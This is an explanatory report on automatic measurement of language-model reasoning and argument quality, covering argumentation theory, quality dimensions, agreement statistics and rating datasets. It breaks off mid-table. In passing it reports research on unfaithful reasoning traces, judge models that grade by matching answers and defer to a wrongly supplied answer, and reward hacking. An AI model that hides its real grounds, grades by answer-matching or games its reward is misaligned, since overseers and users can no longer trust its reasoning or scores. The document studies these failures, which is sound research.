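# Can the quality of a language model's reasoning be measured automatically?

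## What is being measured, and how a measurement is checked

Computational argumentation is the branch of language technology that finds, analyses and scores arguments in text. Its researchers began with arguments written by people in student essays, debates and online forums. Much of their work now concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce arguments in great quantity, and developers also use them to grade arguments. In this report, an *assessor* is any program that scores or ranks arguments or reasoning. An assessor's scores are useful only if they rise and fall with the quality of the argument. Checking this requires a definition of quality and a way to compare the scores with it.

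### One argument and its parts

Suppose a town councillor asks a chatbot about speed limits, and the reply includes this passage:

> The next town cut its limit from 50 to 30 km/h, and road injuries there fell by a fifth within a year. Our streets are much like theirs. So a lower limit would reduce injuries here.

An assessor has to score the chatbot's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises offer support to a conclusion. In the chatbot's argument, the last sentence is the conclusion and the two before it contain the premises. The score should fall if injuries in the next town did not drop, or if the premises are true but have little bearing on the conclusion. It should not change if the chatbot puts the same claims under a bold heading, opens with "clearly", or takes four hundred words to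 make them.

A text's *surface features* are those a writer can change without changing the claims or their support, such as length, layout, fluency, connectives like "therefore", and how confident the text sounds. Its *substance* is what it claims, whether the claims are true or at least acceptable, and whether they support the conclusion.

Logical form is part of an argument's substance, despite its name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument *valid* when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. One of its examples, paraphrased, is that all toasters are golden and all golden things are time machines, so all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid even though every statement in it is false. A *sound* argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. Changing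 the second "all" to "some" makes the toaster argument invalid, though someone skimming the page would hardly notice the edit. Grammar is also an unreliable guide to logical form. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" and "Clinton is a lame duck" have the same grammar, but only the first implies that its subject is the animal named.

The councillor's argument is not deductively valid, but a sensible reader would not mark it down for that. Most everyday reasoning is *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that such reasoning is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, because the premises support the conclusion but new information can defeat that support. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives perception as a clear example. When a wall looks grey, we believe that it is grey, and we are usually right.

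Pollock distinguished two ways of losing such support. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, such as a trial on the councillor's own streets in which injuries rose. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, such as the fact that the next town also rebuilt its three worst junctions that year. Extra premises can therefore spoil this argument, which can't happen to a deductively valid argument in ordinary logic. A score for a defeasible argument depends on the information used to assess it, so an assessor without information about the junctions will score the passage too high even if it handles the logic perfectly.

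### Answers, reasoning, persuasion and faithfulness

A model's reply can have a correct final answer, contain a line of reasoning that is valid (in a loose sense that includes good defeasible arguments), and persuade its readers. Its *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before the final answer, can also be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on to reach that answer. Any of these four properties can occur without the others. Measuring the quality of reasoning means assessing the line of reasoning, but evaluators often end up measuring one of the other three.

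Correct answers are the most common stand-in for good reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (roughly one in six) contained a false step. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the researchers marked the first false claim in each solution without assessing how much the result depended on it.

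Their second finding is more awkward for automatic grading. When models appeared to be checking an argument, much of what they did was compare its final answer with the one they had been given. The researchers asked eight models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, to look for errors with and without the correct answer. With the answer, the models caught many more errors in solutions that ended wrongly, but the researchers found no evidence of improvement on solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. They then took flawed solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that the wrong answer was correct. The models flagged a share of solutions 66 percentage points lower than when they were told the true answer, although the reasoning was the same.

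Persuasion is a different matter again, since it depends on the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rhetorical arguments as starting from opinions that the audience already accepts. A councillor who has always wanted slower traffic will find the passage convincing with or without the junctions. (Argumentation theorists divide quality much more finely, in one scheme into fifteen dimensions, with persuasiveness under a heading of its own.)

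Validity and faithfulness are the two properties that people who study reasoning traces most easily confuse. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues distinguish them in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers. They call a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. This is broader than validity in logic and closer to soundness, because a false premise counts against the trace. Their test of faithfulness is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as it should. If it doesn't, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Other researchers have tested faithfulness by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing them, according to *Lie to Me* (2026).

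Unfaithful traces are common by such tests. *RFEval* (2026) requires the reasoning and answer to take a coherent stance, and the answer to change when the reasoning does. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs failed. Once the analysis controlled for model and task, accuracy did not predict which outputs failed. Nwadike and colleagues report the objection that some tests of this kind treat a trace as unfaithful merely because it omits a cue that influenced the answer. Validity is a separate question, since a model can accurately write down the bad reasoning it used, or write a flawless derivation for an answer it had already reached. The councillor needs to know whether the argument is valid, while someone investigating whether the chatbot conceals its grounds needs to know whether the trace is faithful.

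"Faithful" also has a second technical meaning, which can make the literature confusing. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call a step faithful when the source documents support it, regardless of what happened inside the model. In their test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. They built that set from traces on which three automatic graders disagreed, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

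The guide also ranks the evidence behind claims about reasoning. At the lowest level, an evaluator reports only whether the answers are correct. At the next, the evaluator also publishes the traces but doesn't test them, and at the top, the steps are checked. For checked traces, Nwadike and colleagues propose two measures, the average share of steps that pass and the share of traces in which every step passes. A ten-step trace with one bad step counts as 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second. Where no mechanical check exists, they allow grading against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each, but tell authors to treat the result as weaker evidence. The top level therefore includes both proof checking and grading by a language model, and only the latter is available for the councillor's question.

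### Judge models, rewards and answer keys

A *judge model* is a language model prompted or further trained to assess text. The evaluator gives it a text, usually with a rubric, and asks for a score, a label or a choice between two texts. The instructions can be demanding. *QED-Nano* (2026) has its grader mark mathematical proofs from 0 to 7 and give credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. *BenGER* (2026), which tests models on German legal cases, divides 100 points among ten criteria. Only 10 points are for organisation, terminology and formal correctness, but 20 are for reaching the correct result, so even a rubric designed around legal reasoning gives some credit for the answer as well as the reasoning.

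A *reward* is the number that training pushes a model to increase. Usually, the model writes several answers to a question, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training uses only this number, whether or not it reflects what the designers wanted to measure. If a judge model adds half a point for a confident tone, training will reinforce confidence just as it reinforces better premises. A bias small enough to tolerate in a one-off ranking can therefore become a consistent pattern in the trained model's answers. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward without doing better at what the designers wanted to measure.

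Many tasks in mathematics and code avoid this problem, because a short program can compare the final number with an answer key or run the code against tests, and nobody has to judge the prose. Programs can often check single steps too. Pham and colleagues point out that arithmetic rules and type systems settle whether such steps are correct, whereas errors in textual reasoning are errors of meaning. Answer keys have faults (Yeadon and colleagues found 16 wrong or unphysical reference answers among the 99 exam questions they reviewed closely), but these can be corrected. Questions of policy, ethics or strategy often have no answer key, which leaves only the argument to score. Whether the councillor's town lowers its limit or keeps it, nobody will observe the same year under the other choice. Well-informed people also disagree about whether fewer injuries justify slower journeys, which is partly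 a question of value.

### Comparing an assessor with people

Researchers usually check an assessor by measuring how closely its scores match *reference ratings*, which are human scores for the same texts. Whether the assessor looks excellent or useless can depend on the statistic used to measure the match.

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label. Suppose an expert and an assessor each label the same 100 arguments as strong or weak. The counts below come from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, which uses them for a dialogue-labelling task.

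| | Assessor: strong | Assessor: weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: strong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Expert: weak | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 items, so percent agreement is 0.70. Some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa removes it by working out how often two raters with these habits would agree if each labelled at random:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

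The expert rates 40% of the items "strong" and the assessor rates 30% "strong", so by chance both would choose "strong" on 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the items and "weak" on 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. Observed agreement is 0.70, so κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the expert and the assessor achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

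If an assessor labels every argument "strong" and an expert says "strong" for 95 of the 100, percent agreement is 0.95. Expected agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05, which is also 0.95, so the numerator of kappa is zero, and so is kappa. Kappa is zero for any other share below 100% too, because observed and expected agreement are always equal when one rater uses only one label. If the expert also labels every argument "strong", the formula gives zero divided by zero. People can also give nearly constant labels. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues asked physicists to judge the coherence of each solution; 92.2% of the judgements were identical, and the researchers dropped the question. Two raters who gave that label at that rate, at random, would agree at least 85% of the time.

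Basic kappa treats every disagreement alike, which suits labels better than scores. Krippendorff's alpha weights each disagreement by a distance the user chooses. If the distance is the squared difference, ratings of 4 and 5 are 1 apart, while ratings of 1 and 5 are 16 apart. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if ratings were drawn at random from the whole pool. It also works with several raters and with missing ratings. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used alpha to measure how well judge models agree with themselves across repeated runs. On a task of choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, the most consistent of their three judges gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases, with an alpha of 0.563.

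Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which uses it as a first screen for judge models, gives the formula:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for an item, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The correlation depends only on how far scores are from their rater's average, so adding a constant to all of one rater's scores doesn't change it. If experts give three arguments 1, 2 and 3 and an assessor gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, percent agreement is zero and kappa is −0.125. This shift doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to rank answers, but one who wants to reject everything below 3 would keep two arguments that the experts' scores would rule out.

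Rank correlation compares only the order of scores, so it can miss changes in the scores themselves. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of pairs that two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. In *BenGER*, dropping the points for form and rescaling the rest lowered the average scores of all twelve systems on one set of cases by 1.6 to 4.4 points, but both rank correlations between the old and new tables were still exactly 1.00.

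People also disagree with each other, so no value of any of these statistics is good in itself. *Judge's Verdict* therefore compares a judge model's average kappa with the average among human raters, which was 0.801 in its data on the accuracy of answers. The models that came within one standard deviation of the human average scored between 0.781 and 0.816. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a similar median kappa of 0.78 between judge models and experts across the ten studies it examined for that statistic.

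Even with a perfect kappa, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio observe. If tired experts favour longer essays, a program that counts words will agree with them rather well, and no agreement statistic can be used to detect that neither was rating the argument. Psychologists call this a problem of validity, using the word in yet another sense, for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) divides the problem into three questions: whether the evaluators have clearly defined the property, whether the task captures it, and whether it bears on the harms that prompted the evaluation. Defining the property is already hard for arguments, because "the premises support the conclusion" does not specify how much support is enough or which objections a good argument has to answer.

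## What argumentation theory counts as a good argument

### Parts, criteria, questions and rules

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the law courts as a model for how claims are supported. A court treats testimony about events, the interpretation of a statute and a plea of exemption as different kinds of statement, and tests each in its own way. Logicians had mostly distinguished only between premises and conclusion, but Toulmin argued that everyday reasoning needs distinctions as fine as the law's.

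Toulmin's best-known example is the *claim* that Harry is a British subject. A listener can ask "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker then gives *data*, or grounds: Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener can accept this and still ask "How do you get there?" The speaker then has to state a *warrant*, a general rule that permits the step, rather than more facts about Harry. In Harry's case, the warrant is that people from Bermuda generally have British nationality by birth. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the remaining parts. Since the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a *qualifier* such as "presumably". A listener who doubts the rule itself can ask for its *backing*, in this case the statutes on nationality. A *rebuttal* is an exception to the rule, for instance that Harry's parents were foreigners or that he has since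 become an American.

The councillor's passage supplies data (the injury figures and the similarity of the streets) and a claim. It leaves out the warrant, which must be something like "a speed limit that worked in one town will generally work in a similar one", and the backing, which might be a study of many towns. It also has no qualifier. The rebuilt junctions count as a rebuttal, a term Toulmin used broadly enough to cover both of Pollock's kinds of defeater. As Toulmin noted, speakers normally appeal to data explicitly and to warrants implicitly, so an assessor has to work out the missing warrant before judging the step from data to claim.

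Toulmin's layout shows where an argument can fail, but not how good it is. He thought a critic has to know the field to judge that. Verheij repeats three of Toulmin's warrants: a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton, and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. They are worded alike, but a critic would check the first against biological classification, the second against the law, and the third against population statistics.

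The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* credits Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair, at the University of Windsor in Canada, with championing the study of everyday argument as a distinct field. Their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* offers something closer to a marking scheme, in which the premises of a good argument are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the matching fallacies as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion. An opponent who answered the chatbot by calling the next town's mayor a crook would be giving an irrelevant reason. The chatbot risks a hasty conclusion because it generalises from one town and one year.

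The criteria require premises to be acceptable rather than true, because people in a dispute often cannot establish what is true. In discussion notes from McMaster University, one participant objects that an argument with false premises can then count as good. Another asks who decides what is true, and points out that if truth is only what people agree on, it is the same as acceptability. After thirty years of research and criticism, Blair concluded in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that the three criteria still have a place, though in much-modified roles.

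Sufficiency is hard to apply as it stands, because "enough" means different things for an eyewitness report, a statistic and an analogy. Douglas Walton's answer was to describe common patterns of argument, or *schemes*, and to attach a list of *critical questions* to each. Suppose the chatbot adds that traffic engineers recommend 30 km/h. This fits the scheme for expert opinion: a source is an expert in some field and asserts something within that field, so it is presumably true. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Walton's six questions for this scheme:

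- How credible is the expert as a source?
- Does the claim fall within the expert's field?
- What did the expert say that implies the claim?
- Is the expert personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the expert's assertion rest on evidence?

Most of these questions can't be asked about the chatbot's new sentence, because it names no engineer or institution. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) counts unnamed sources among the most common problems in everyday appeals to experts.

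Walton treats arguments from expert opinion as reasonable but defeasible. He reports an objection by Mizrahi, who cites evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance and infers that their word gives a conclusion little support, even when every premise is true. Walton replies that Mizrahi reduces the scheme to "an expert says so, therefore it is so", and that the right response to fallible experts is to question them. This seems fair, but whoever questions the experts still has the difficult task of finding the answers, and Walton himself observes that laypeople find it hard to challenge experts. The text of an argument seldom contains the answers either, which limits how useful it is for programs to generate critical questions.

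In *Rules for Critical Discussion*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst (2007) judge arguments as moves in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement. Their theory, *pragma-dialectics*, has ten rules. The parties must not stop each other from stating or doubting a view, and anyone who advances a view must defend it on request. An attack must address the view the other side really holds. Arguments must be relevant, speakers are responsible for the premises they leave unstated, and a conclusive defence must start from accepted premises. The other rules concern argument schemes, logical validity, how a discussion ends and clear wording. A fallacy is a breach of one of these rules, and *Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, by Jones, Delf and colleagues, teaches fallacies to students this way. A straw man, for example, breaks the rule against attacking a view the other side doesn't hold.

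The rules describe an ideal, which LibreTexts' *Pragma-Dialectics* calls a "utopian world", where people would sooner resolve an argument than win it. According to *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, the theory treats accepting and disagreeing as public commitments. The rules make no demands on what a speaker privately believes, so the theory is easier to apply to a chatbot than a theory of sincere belief.

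### Fifteen dimensions

By 2017, researchers had built programs that scored student essays for organisation, forum posts for persuasiveness and debate arguments for convincingness, but they had no shared definition of quality. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument quality and combined them into fifteen dimensions. Three of these are broad dimensions that each cover a group of narrower ones, and each comes from a different tradition: logic, rhetoric or dialectic (the study of argument as an exchange between parties).

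*Cogency* comes from Johnson and Blair. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, and each criterion has its own dimension. A premise has *local acceptability* if it is rationally worthy of belief, and *local relevance* if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion. The premises have *local sufficiency* if together they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

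*Effectiveness* is success in persuading the target audience, or in strengthening its agreement. The five dimensions below it go back largely to Aristotle's work on rhetoric:

- *Credibility*: the argument makes its author worthy of belief.
- *Emotional appeal*: it creates emotions that make the audience more open to the author's case.
- *Clarity*: the language is correct and largely unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression.
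- *Appropriateness*: the language supports credibility and emotion, and is in proportion to the issue.
- *Arrangement*: the issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order.

*Reasonableness* draws mostly on van Eemeren and Grootendorst. Reasonable argumentation helps to resolve the issue sufficiently and in a way the audience accepts. *Global acceptability* means that the audience accepts both the use of these arguments for the issue and how the author states them. *Global relevance* means that the argumentation helps people reach a final conclusion. *Global sufficiency*, which draws partly on Toulmin's rebuttals, means that the argumentation adequately answers the counter-arguments an author could anticipate. It is limited to those because the number of possible objections could be infinite. The fifteenth dimension is *overall quality*.

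In the merger, Wachsmuth and colleagues dropped "strength" because theorists had never defined it clearly, and they folded "well-formedness", under which they had listed Walton's schemes, into cogency. Toulmin's warrant and backing also have no dimension of their own. Either a doubtful rule or too few facts can lower local sufficiency, so a writer can't tell from a low score whether to look for a better rule or more data.

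### One argument, fifteen scores

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three raters score debate-forum texts on every dimension from 1 (low) to 3 (high). On that scale, someone who has checked the injury figures but has not heard about the junctions might score the councillor's passage like this:

| Dimension | Score | Reason | What the rater needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local acceptability | 2 | The figures are right, but the passage gives no evidence that the streets are alike | Facts about both towns |
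| Local relevance | 3 | Results from a similar town bear directly on what would happen here | Some idea of how speed affects injuries |
| Local sufficiency | 2 | One town over one year gives some support, but injuries vary from year to year anyway | Other possible causes, and results elsewhere |
| **Cogency** | 2 | Relevant premises give moderate support | All of the above |
| Credibility | 2 | The exact figures help, but they have no source | Whom the audience trusts |
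| Emotional appeal | 2 | The passage mentions injuries without trying to move anyone | The audience's feelings |
| Clarity | 3 | The sentences are short and plain | Almost nothing |
| Appropriateness | 3 | A sober tone suits a decision about road safety | The occasion |
| Arrangement | 3 | Evidence, comparison and conclusion come in a natural order | Almost nothing |
| **Effectiveness** | 2 | Supporters will agree, but someone worried about journey times has little reason to change sides | The audience's existing views |
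| Global acceptability | 3 | Both camps would accept injuries as a fair consideration | Who is in the debate |
| Global relevance | 2 | The passage bears on safety but not on the price in slower journeys | What the debate is about |
| Global sufficiency | 1 | It answers no objection | The usual objections |
| **Reasonableness** | 2 | It helps to settle part of the dispute | The state of the debate |
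| **Overall quality** | 2 | A clear but incomplete case | All of the above |

A stricter rater could justify a 1 for local sufficiency. The 2 for emotional appeal follows Wachsmuth and colleagues' raters, who gave that score to 235 of the 304 texts they all recognised as arguments, many of which made no use of emotion.

If the rater learns about the rebuilt junctions, local sufficiency drops to 1, and cogency probably drops too, because the junctions are another possible explanation for the fall in injuries. Clarity, arrangement and appropriateness stay at 3. Effectiveness falls only if the audience also learns about the junctions.

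The passage's weakest score, for global sufficiency, is typical of the forum texts. The raters' majority score was 1 for 231 of the 304 texts, and only one text earned a 3. Its author opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the obvious environmental objection by pointing out that compostable bottles were coming onto the market.

People may have trouble distinguishing fifteen separate scores. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) set out to build a larger collection of rated arguments based on the same theory, but their raters, who had advanced degrees in linguistics, struggled to tell the dimensions apart. The researchers kept cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality as scores and turned the other dimensions into questions to guide the raters, who still often disagreed.

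### What a rater has to know

A rater can judge clarity and arrangement from the text alone. Judging appropriateness also requires knowing the occasion, which the rater can often infer from the text. Local acceptability and local sufficiency depend on facts about the world, and the global dimensions depend on what others in the debate have said or would say. Credibility, emotional appeal and effectiveness depend on the audience. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) make a similar distinction in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*. They expect features of the language to reflect an argument's arrangement, but judging relevance requires context, and judging acceptability requires knowledge of the topic.

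Automatic scoring should therefore be easiest for clarity and arrangement, and hardest for qualities that depend on information outside the text. A language model's training data can supply some of that information. Broad training data will include the standard objections to lower speed limits, so the model has a fair chance of judging global sufficiency correctly. The data is much less likely to include what the next town did to its junctions, or what this councillor already believes.

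An early experiment gave a different pattern. Wachsmuth and Werner trained simple statistical models to predict the raters' average scores for the 304 texts from features such as wording, spelling, pronouns and length. They tested the models only on topics absent from the training data. The models did significantly better than guessing the average on eleven of the fifteen dimensions. The four exceptions were clarity, local relevance, credibility and emotional appeal. The largest gain was on local sufficiency, where the average error fell from 0.39 to 0.30 points.

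Length explains much of this. A model that used only measures of length also reached 0.30 on local sufficiency, and on overall quality it did slightly better than the model that used every feature. Longer arguments tended to get higher scores, so a program could predict a judgement about support without examining the support. Wachsmuth and Werner suggest that clarity may be too subjective to predict well. The corpus is small and the method old, but the result shows that a program can predict a score even when the text doesn't contain the grounds for it, and can fail to predict a score that a reader would settle by reading the text.

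### Persuasion, logic and the audience

The overall score has no formula. Wachsmuth and Werner describe it as a subjective weighting of the other fourteen dimensions, which include persuasion as well as logic. In the 2017 data, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness. Cogency and effectiveness correlated with each other at 0.81. Some correlation is expected in theory, because Aristotle counted good reasoning among the means of persuasion. Raters who like an argument may also score it higher on every dimension, and the correlations can't separate the two explanations.

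One forum text supports the bottle ban on the grounds that "big companies get 1000% of the profit". The raters' majority scores for the text were 2 for cogency, 3 for local acceptability and 3 overall. An assessor that learns to predict the overall score doesn't learn which qualities the raters based it on.

Philosophers disagree about whether an argument's quality can be independent of its audience. *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation* quotes Charles Hamblin's view that truth and validity "presuppose a God's-eye-view of the arena". Hamblin held that an argument may be acceptable to one party and not to another, and that a critic who tries to adjudicate has only their own basis for doing so. Christopher Tindale, who defends a rhetorical theory, judges a premise by whether the intended audience would accept it without further support. People also argue for different purposes. The councillor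 may want to win a vote, reach a compromise with shopkeepers or find out what would happen, and the best argument for one of these purposes may not be the best for another.

*Arguing with Arguments* (Siegel, 2023) defends the view that an argument is good to the extent that its premises warrant belief in its conclusion, whether or not it persuades anyone. Siegel had already taken up an "impersonal" and "transcultural" conception of quality in *Argument Quality and Cultural Difference* (2000). His main objection to pragma-dialectics is that people can follow all its rules and still agree on something they have no good reason to believe. For example, two councillors who both assume, without evidence, that drivers ignore speed limits could follow the rules and conclude that a lower limit is pointless.

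Van Eemeren replies, in a passage Siegel quotes, that this cannot happen if the starting points and rules have passed critical tests and the discussants use the best ones available. Siegel answers that those tests check only whether the procedure resolves disagreements and whether the parties accept it, and that neither is evidence for the conclusion. Van Eemeren concedes in a footnote that requiring agreement may lead people to reject good arguments and accept bad ones. He also thinks that on questions of ethics or policy, agreement between the parties is usually a better guide than objective truth. Siegel responds that people give reasons for these judgements too, and that others can assess how well the reasons support the judgements.

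The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Siegel accepts persuasion and the resolution of disputes as legitimate measures, but gives priority to support for the conclusion. He does not require the conclusion to be certain or even true, since a well-supported belief can be false. On the other side, *The Social Epistemology of Argument* defends criteria that are sensitive to the audience, but distinguishes *acceptability*, what people ought to accept, from *acceptance*, what they do accept. The fifteen dimensions include both under the name "acceptability". A premise is locally acceptable if it is worthy of belief, while an argument is globally acceptable if the audience accepts it.

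Siegel's separation is useful for measuring a language model's reasoning even if Hamblin is right that nobody judges from outside. A rater can fix the available information and ask how far the premises support the conclusion, then ask separately how a particular audience would react. Hoffmann and Catrambone aim more modestly to identify objectively bad arguments. They propose eight criteria that go beyond acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and report two studies of how often students violate them.

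### Instructing language models with the theory

Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, reviewed 83 papers published since the 2017 survey. They classed the papers by main topic: 24 on what quality means, 30 on what influences people's perception of it, 21 on new computational models and eight on something else. About two-thirds of the work on what quality means concerned the ideal argument, and the rest concerned minimum standards, such as the absence of fallacies. The influences on perception included an argument's length and the audience's politics or personality. Two of the studies indicated that such audience traits often affect persuasion more than an argument's language does.

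The reviewers concluded that the field had been held back by researchers' differing definitions of quality and by differences in how people perceive it. Their main example comes from the debate website Kialo, where someone argues against censoring *Huckleberry Finn* on the ground that Twain captured everyday Midwestern speech. Users rate the impact of such claims from 1 to 5, and the site asks them to give persuasiveness and relevance equal weight. A model trained on these votes receives only the claims and the ratings, which don't show whether users followed the instructions, and it may learn accidental patterns in the data.

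Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues propose telling the model what to assess, for example by asking it to rate a claim as a contribution to public deliberation for a reader of low literacy. The developer would take a model that already follows instructions and fine-tune it on further instructions that cover the goals of arguing, definitions of the dimensions, types of audience, background on the topic and ethical constraints. Many of these instructions could come from existing datasets and their guidelines for raters. The developer would then use prompts to adapt the model to each new task. For local acceptability, the researchers suggest also training the model to check premises against a knowledge base or a collection of texts.

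This position paper rests on the survey and some preliminary tests. It acknowledges that training on argumentation theory may be no better than general training in following instructions, and that human-made training data would carry the biases and values of the people who wrote it. It also warns that the information a reliable assessment needs, particularly about the audience, may be unavailable. The proposal's clearest benefit is that it makes the developer choose a standard. An instruction can specify Siegel's kind of quality as easily as a particular audience's reaction, and a score for either is easier to interpret than a single number for overall quality.

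## Where the human ratings come from and how far experts agree

People have to rate arguments by whichever standard a developer picks before anyone can check an assessor's scores. Researchers have asked raters to give a score, answer yes or no, or choose between two arguments. The raters have been experts, students and paid members of the public. They disagree a good deal, which limits how closely any assessor can match their ratings.

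### Five datasets

Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych asked crowd workers, paid online for small tasks, which of two arguments from a debate website was more convincing. Their dataset, UKPConvArg, covers about 16,000 pairs. Five workers judged each pair, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025). About 3,900 workers took part, all from the United States. They also explained their choices in their own words, and Habernal and Gurevych sorted these reasons into 17 kinds, such as an argument being abusive, being hard to follow or having more facts. The researchers then used the workers' choices to rank the arguments on each side of each issue.

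These rankings supplied the texts for the Dagstuhl-15512 corpus, the ratings that Wachsmuth and colleagues published with their fifteen dimensions. For each side of 16 issues, they took the five top-ranked texts and five others of varying rank, 320 in all. Seven of the researchers first tried out the dimensions on 20 online comments, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was no higher than 0.22 on any dimension. They rewrote the guidelines and cut the scale from four points to three, because raters had seldom chosen the lowest or highest score. Three of them, chosen for their availability, then scored the whole corpus. Several dimensions depend on facts outside the text, and the three were experts on argumentation, not on the subjects under debate, such as plastic bottles. Even so, they chose "cannot judge" only once in more than 14,000 ratings.

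*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents the largest of the five datasets, IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30k, which has 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. Most of the writers were crowd workers, who had at most 210 characters per argument and could earn a bonus for quality. Ten other workers per argument then said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion.

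Gretz and colleagues combined ten such votes into a score, giving more weight to workers who usually agreed with others. If a worker with a weight of 0.2 votes yes and two with weights of 0.1 vote no, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, where a plain average would give 0.33. They also tried a statistical model called MACE, which estimates the probability that "yes" is the true answer and so pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. New workers then compared pairs of arguments that the two methods ranked differently. In the pairs where these workers mostly agreed with each other, they sided with MACE 55% of the time, so neither method was clearly better. Three experts also rated 100 of the arguments on ten of the fifteen dimensions. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths differed most in global relevance and effectiveness, so a high score in this dataset seems to mean mainly that an argument is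 on topic and persuasive.

GAQCorpus, by Lauscher and colleagues, has 5,285 longer texts: answers from a question-and-answer site, debate posts and restaurant reviews. In a review, the star rating serves as the claim and the text as its support. Raters scored cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality from 1 to 5. Some texts have ratings from ten crowd workers, others from one to three linguists, and 1,138 from both groups.

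In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) returned to pairwise choices to build the Webis-ArgQuality-20 corpus, but with a cheaper method. Comparing every pair among its 1,271 arguments would take more than 800,000 judgments for each dimension. They instead sampled the pairs and fitted a model in which an argument that beats a strong opponent will probably beat a weaker one too. They inferred logical, rhetorical, dialectical and overall scores from 41,859 judgments and reported cost savings of up to 93%. Webis (2020), the research group that distributes the corpus, supplies the raw choices as well as the scores.

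### Two sets of figures for the same experts

Published figures for the agreement among the three Dagstuhl experts differ. Wachsmuth and Werner report alphas from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the dimension. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, report 0.17 to 0.45.

The ranges differ because Wachsmuth and colleagues, in the original 2017 paper, calculated alpha for whichever two of the three experts agreed most on each dimension, while Mirzakhmedova and colleagues used all three. Wachsmuth and Werner repeated the higher range without mentioning that it came from the pairs that agreed most. The lower range better shows how well one expert's score predicts another's. The current release of the *Dagstuhl-15512 ArgQuality corpus* (2017) includes every rater's scores, so readers can check the calculation.

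The table gives both sets of alphas and the share of texts that all three experts scored identically. The last column comes from a companion study in which crowd workers rated the same texts.

| Dimension | Alpha, closest two experts | Alpha, all three experts | Same score from all three | Alpha, crowd average and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | 0.44 | 0.38 | 40.1% | 0.27 |
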